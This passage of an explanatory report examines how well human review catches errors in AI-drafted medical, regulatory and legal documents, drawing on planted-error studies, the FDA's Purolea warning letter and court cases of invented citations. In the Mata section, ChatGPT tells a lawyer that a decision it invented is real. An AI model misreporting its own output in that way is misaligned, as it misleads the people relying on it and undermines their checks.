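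There is less evidence that insertion makes whole documents more accurate. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists from data, altering some of the facts to see whether it would follow the data or its memory. A model then answered questions using only the obituaries. With no examples in the prompt, it answered 71.8% correctly from the SymGen obituaries and 69.1% from those written the ordinary way. With two examples, ordinary writing scored slightly higher, 79.3% to 78.6%. This may be partly because the SymGen obituaries left out more information, which counted against them.

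SymGen can also have the program do arithmetic, which would help with derived values such as means. On school mathematics problems with large numbers substituted in, GPT-4 got 75% right using SymGen and 64% when it did the arithmetic itself. Both methods scored 95% on the original problems.

These models are old, and basketball statistics are much tidier than toxicology reports, but the case for insertion rests mainly on how it works. A program that copies 15 from a table will not turn it into 11, so the remaining risks are a wrong table, a wrong field and wrong words around the number. Masimov and colleagues found that wrong numbers were the most common hallucination, which makes it especially attractive to have a program, rather than the model, copy the numbers.

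### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in a document and counting how many they find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several such studies. In one by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and about the same share of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%.

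In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They recorded an average of 4.2 errors per reading in reports with five to seven planted errors, so they found at most 84% of the planted errors. They raised almost no false alarms on clean reports. But they judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, even though the researchers had designed every planted error to be significant.

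Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians noticed when they reviewed model-written summaries. The clinicians found 50.4% unaided.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a draft with three errors, assuming the reviewer catches or misses each one independently.

| Reviewers and task | Share caught | Chance of catching all three |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, planted errors | 25–33% | 2–4% |
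| Clinicians, omissions in summaries | 50.4% | 13% |
| Radiologists, missing words | 61.8% | 24% |
| Radiologists, five to seven planted errors | At most 84% | At most 59% |

To have a 95% chance of catching all three, a reviewer would need to catch each one more than 98% of the time. None of these groups came close to that rate, and people in a study may be more careful than they would be on a busy day. The tasks differ too much to rank the reviewers.

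AI-drafted replies to patients show why editing is a poor measure of review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them, and the time savings were inconsistent. A clinician may soften a reply's tone and shorten two paragraphs but still miss a wrong dose.

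### Whether links and flags help

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested links to the source by asking 60 people to check basketball summaries against a table of statistics. Some summaries contained one wrong number, off by no more than two. In half of the summaries, readers could hover over a number to see where it came from. With these links, they decided 20% faster and felt slightly more confident, but were no more likely to find the error.

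The way the researchers planted the errors may explain this. They replaced a reference with one to a different field, so the wrong number linked to a cell that did contain that number, and a reader had to notice that it was the wrong cell. Similarly, a link from "The NOAEL was 50" to the top dose in a toxicology report would confirm only that the report contains a 50. Links seem useful mainly for saving time, which reviewers could then use to check more values.

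CARE flags sentences in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out. With these flags, clinicians' own detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, and they took no longer. Bedi and colleagues' more prominent figure of 79.0% also counts omissions that only the software flagged, so it applies only if clinicians act on those flags. The test included only three clinicians and 75 reviews. In separate tests on hospital summaries, CARE flagged 62–66% of the source sentences, so a reader checking every flag would still have to read most of the record.

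### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

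This experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy was significantly worse with wrong AI advice than it had been without any advice. The paper also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help.

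Rating a mammogram takes judgment, but a reviewer can usually settle whether a NOAEL is 15 or 50 by finding the right page. Automation bias in document review probably takes a different form, in which the reviewer accepts a plausible number without looking for the page. That temptation is mild with a 119-page set of reports but would be strong with the 18,870 pages behind one of AutoIND's drafts.

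### Can review be the only safeguard?

The best evidence for relying on reviewers comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, which reports a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI system. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses and often described them as mild. They usually caught the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% excludes any hallucinations they missed, so the lower overall error rate is stronger evidence than the claim that they caught most hallucinations.

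Review can also remove most errors from a bad draft. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes and similar tools, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Many speech recognition errors are nonsense in context, though, which makes them easier to spot than a wrong but plausible dose.

Human review suits drafting unusually well if the reviewer compares every statement with its source. The reviewer has the sources, most checks require only comparison, and a person who knows the patient or the drug can catch errors that no program would recognize.

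The case against human review is that people rarely have time for it. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. VeriFact's clinicians needed about two and a half minutes per statement to search a patient's records, and at that pace, checking a 29-sentence note would take more than an hour. A scribe's note needs less searching because the clinician was in the room, but 4.5 minutes still allows only about nine seconds per sentence, including corrections.

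Reviewers clearly make drafts safer, but the planted-error studies are strong evidence against relying on reviewers alone. Checking the source tables once and having a program copy the values would leave reviewers with fewer numbers to compare and more time to check reasons and directions and look for omissions.

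## Case reports from courts and drug regulation

A case report starts with an error that somebody happened to notice in real use. The total number of errors is unknown, unlike in studies where researchers plant them, so case reports can't give an error rate. They can show how a mistake got past the people who should have caught it. Courts have produced hundreds of public reports about AI-written documents, while drug regulation has produced very few.

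### The Purolea warning letter

FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from October 28 to 30, 2025. The company told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. In the warning letter that followed on April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA wrote that the company had used AI to create drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits a drug must meet, such as how much active ingredient it contains. A master production record is the recipe that workers follow for each batch.

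FDA found that the company hadn't reviewed its AI-written documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules. The company had also sold its drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug of the right quality. According to FDA, when investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent had never told it so.

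Checking only what the agent wrote would not have revealed the missing advice about validation. It is unclear whether the agent was at fault, because FDA doesn't describe what the company asked it. The agent should have mentioned validation if the company asked for everything a manufacturer must do before selling a drug, but it would have had little reason to if the request was only for a mixing procedure. The explanation also came from the company, which had an obvious interest in blaming its software.

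The FDA's letter doesn't identify any false statement or wrong value in the AI-written documents either. It is therefore good evidence that a company relied on them without reviewing them, but not evidence of hallucination as Huang and colleagues define it.

Most of the letter is about problems unrelated to AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility. The company had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes, and hadn't adequately tested its ingredients. A company this careless might well have skipped process validation even if it hadn't used an AI agent. It had stopped making drugs by the time FDA sent the letter, although some of its products were still on sale.

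The letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the earlier letters addressed whether an AI system was itself a medical device that FDA should regulate. The letter to Purolea is therefore the only one of the four about documents that AI wrote for a drug manufacturer.

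### What the duty of review covers

The rule FDA applied, 21 CFR 211.22, is much older than language models. It requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit. Paragraph (a), as printed in govinfo's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019), gives the unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit can also review production records to make sure they contain no errors, or that any errors were fully investigated.

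FDA cited paragraph (c) for the AI-written documents. That paragraph makes the quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity (FindLaw, *§ 21.211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*). FDA evidently believes the duty to approve a document includes a duty to read it and check that it is correct. The duty is the same whether a chemist, a consultant or a language model wrote the document.

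Specifications deserve this attention because one wrong value can change the result of every later test. Suppose each tablet of a drug should contain between 9 and 11 mg of the active ingredient, but an AI agent writes the range as 8 to 12 mg. The laboratory would then pass a tablet containing 8.5 mg, even though it measured the tablet accurately and followed the written specification.

A second rule, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, requires the quality unit to review each batch's records for compliance with the approved written procedures before the company releases the batch. If a procedure lacks a necessary step, a batch made without that step will still comply. An omission in an AI-written procedure can therefore go unnoticed through any number of batch reviews, and the best chance of catching it is before the unit approves the procedure.

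FDA told Purolea that if it resumed production and used AI for this work, an authorized person in the quality unit would have to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Such a review wouldn't have helped much if the reviewer knew as little about the rules as the company claimed to. FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which seems the more useful remedy for an omission.

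DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) notes that FDA does not prohibit manufacturers from using AI to help with such work. It also connects the letter to a principle in FDA's draft guidance on AI, that companies must validate an AI system for how they use it. The letter doesn't cite that guidance. It requires human review of the AI's output, which is a separate safeguard from testing the system beforehand. A drafting system that performed well in validation could still get a particular dose wrong.

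### Does FDA's guidance on AI cover drafting?

The Purolea letter concerned manufacturing documents. For a company that uses a model to draft a drug application, the most relevant FDA document is the draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

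The guidance doesn't address AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission". But this exclusion applies only to uses that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Someone who reads the example without this condition could easily conclude that FDA has exempted all drafting.

The condition is hard to apply because a summary affects safety mainly when it is wrong. If a model copies the NOAEL correctly, its draft affects the patient no differently than a human-written one would. If it gives the top dose instead, and someone calculates from the summary, a volunteer's first dose could more than triple, as in the rat example. A company has to decide whether the exclusion applies before it knows whether the summary will be correct.

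The table gives a reading of the exclusion's wording for five uses. FDA hasn't ruled on any of them.

| Use of AI | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling the work of a writing team | Yes |
| Correcting grammar in a finished summary | Probably, if no value or meaning changes |
| Summarizing a toxicology report that a toxicologist then checks line by line | Arguable |
| Extracting the NOAEL that someone will use to set the first human dose | Probably not |
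| Writing a drug's specifications, as Purolea did | Probably not, because they affect drug quality |

FDA encourages companies to contact it early if they are unsure. For covered uses, the guidance proposes seven steps. A company would define the question the AI helps to answer, define the AI's role in answering it, and assess the risk. It would then plan how to show that the AI's output is credible, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the AI is adequate for that role. The amount of evidence should match the risk.

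In the NOAEL example, the question would be which dose was the highest harmless one, and the AI's role would be to find that dose in the report and write it in the summary. The risk depends on how much weight the AI's answer carries compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be.

PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, supported the exclusion but asked FDA to state that such uses are outside its regulatory authority, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. This would go considerably further than the draft, where the exclusion only limits what one guidance document discusses. A company is still responsible for an incorrect application, whatever software it used.

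The guidance, a draft from January 2025, is still not final. The FDA drug center's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still describes it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as pending. The software company IntuitionLabs also called it a draft in an article updated in October 2026. Even a final version would only make recommendations, whereas 21 CFR 211.22 is already binding.

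In January 2026, FDA published guiding principles for AI in drug development, written with the European Medicines Agency. In July, RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026) reported that FDA's drug center also planned guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. FDA (2026) now calls the technology "super intelligence" under an executive order, so finding these documents may require a different search term.

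### Four kinds of error in court filings

Court cases give much more detail about hallucinated text than the Purolea letter, because judges often describe the errors one by one. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A lawyer had used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline, and his firm filed a brief citing decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the decisions.

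The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the reply was yes. When the court ordered copies, he and a colleague filed text that ChatGPT had also invented. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case illustrates why a model's answer about its own output is a poor check.

Lawyers have continued to cite invented decisions since then, and not only in private practice. A November 2026 example involved a Crown prosecutor who had cited an invented case.

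A brief can also contain invented quotations from real decisions. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and then checked the result for errors with other AI programs. The court imposed a $10,000 sanction but declined to award legal fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the fabricated quotations either.

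In *Leiske v. Kidd*, an attempted repair made an error harder to see. The filing no longer had quotation marks around the invented quotations, but it still contained the false propositions. A checker can search a decision for an invented quotation in seconds, and finding no match shows that the quotation is false. Once the same words appear as a paraphrase, the checker has to read the decision and judge whether it supports them.

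In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), about nine of the 27 citations in a brief filed with a federal court in California were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. After the court's special master, a retired judge, asked about two of the citations, the lawyers filed a corrected version without them, but it still contained at least six AI-generated errors. The special master wrote that the original brief had nearly persuaded him, and that he discovered the problem only when he looked up the decisions to learn more.

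The errors in *Lacey* also passed from one law firm to another. A lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another, who put the material into the brief without knowing where it came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. A regulatory writer who receives a summary table from another department could be in the same position.

The table compares these errors with their equivalents in a drug application.

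| Error in a brief | Example | How to find it | Equivalent in a drug application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented decision | *Mata* | Look up the name | A study that never took place |
| Invented quotation from a real decision | *Noland* | Search the decision for the words | A value credited to a report that doesn't contain it |
| False proposition with no quotation marks | *Leiske* | Read the decision | A false conclusion about a real study |
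| Important decision left out | None of these cases | Research the law independently | Missing dose-formulation analysis |

The first two errors are far easier to prove than the others. A court can establish that a decision doesn't exist without making any legal judgment, whereas a lawyer accused of misreading a real decision can argue about what it means.

In litigation, unlike in most drafting, an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. This safeguard worked in *Mata* but failed in *Noland*, and it is weaker when both sides use AI. In a Mississippi case in June 2026, both sides filed invented citations. If neither side reads the cited decisions, the judge and court staff have to do all the checking.

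### What the counts measure

By one reported count, cases of AI hallucination in court rose from 25 in early 2025 to 249 in the fourth quarter of that year. If the first figure also covers a full quarter, that is a tenfold increase in less than a year. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI-assisted briefs became ten times less reliable. The number of reported cases depends on several things at once:

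reported cases = N × e × d × r

Here N is the number of filings that lawyers or litigants prepared with AI, e is the share of those filings that contain a hallucination, d is the share of hallucinations that somebody notices, and r is the share of noticed cases that a tracker finds and lists. If the number of filings prepared with AI quadrupled and opponents became two and a half times as likely to notice an error, reported cases would rise tenfold even if e stayed the same. The error rate could even have fallen, because models improved during 2025 while their use spread and judges became more alert to invented citations.

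The error rate can't be calculated from reported cases because nobody has a reliable count of filings prepared with AI. If 249 reported cases came from 100,000 such filings, the rate would be about one in 400, but if they came from ten million, it would be about one in 40,000. Both figures would understate the true error rate because they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

Reported cases are also a poor guide to which errors are most common. Anyone with access to a legal database can detect an invented decision, and a judge who finds one has good reason to write about it. A misstated holding is harder to detect, and an omitted decision may never come up. A tracker could therefore contain mostly invented citations even if misstated holdings were much more common in the filings.

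Some listed cases may not involve AI. One tracker included a case whose lawyer denied using it. People also misremember citations, copy them wrongly and take them from other people's briefs without checking, so a false citation doesn't prove that a model wrote it. A lawyer's account is weak evidence either way, since lawyers might deny using AI to avoid embarrassment or blame it for their own carelessness. The most convincing cases are ones like *Mata*, where the lawyer described what he did and the court had a record of it.

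These problems are worse for drug applications. A court brief is normally public and an opponent reads it closely, but FDA generally keeps an IND confidential. If FDA reviewers notice a wrong NOAEL, they can ask the company to correct it without publishing anything. The corrections to briefing documents for Carvykti and imetelstat are public mainly because the documents were. The near absence of published cases of AI errors in INDs is therefore very weak evidence that such errors are rare.

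An error that no reviewer notices leaves even less trace. If a summary gave the NOAEL as 5 mg/kg instead of 15, nobody would be hurt and the number would look reasonable, so the company might never have a reason to reopen the toxicology report.
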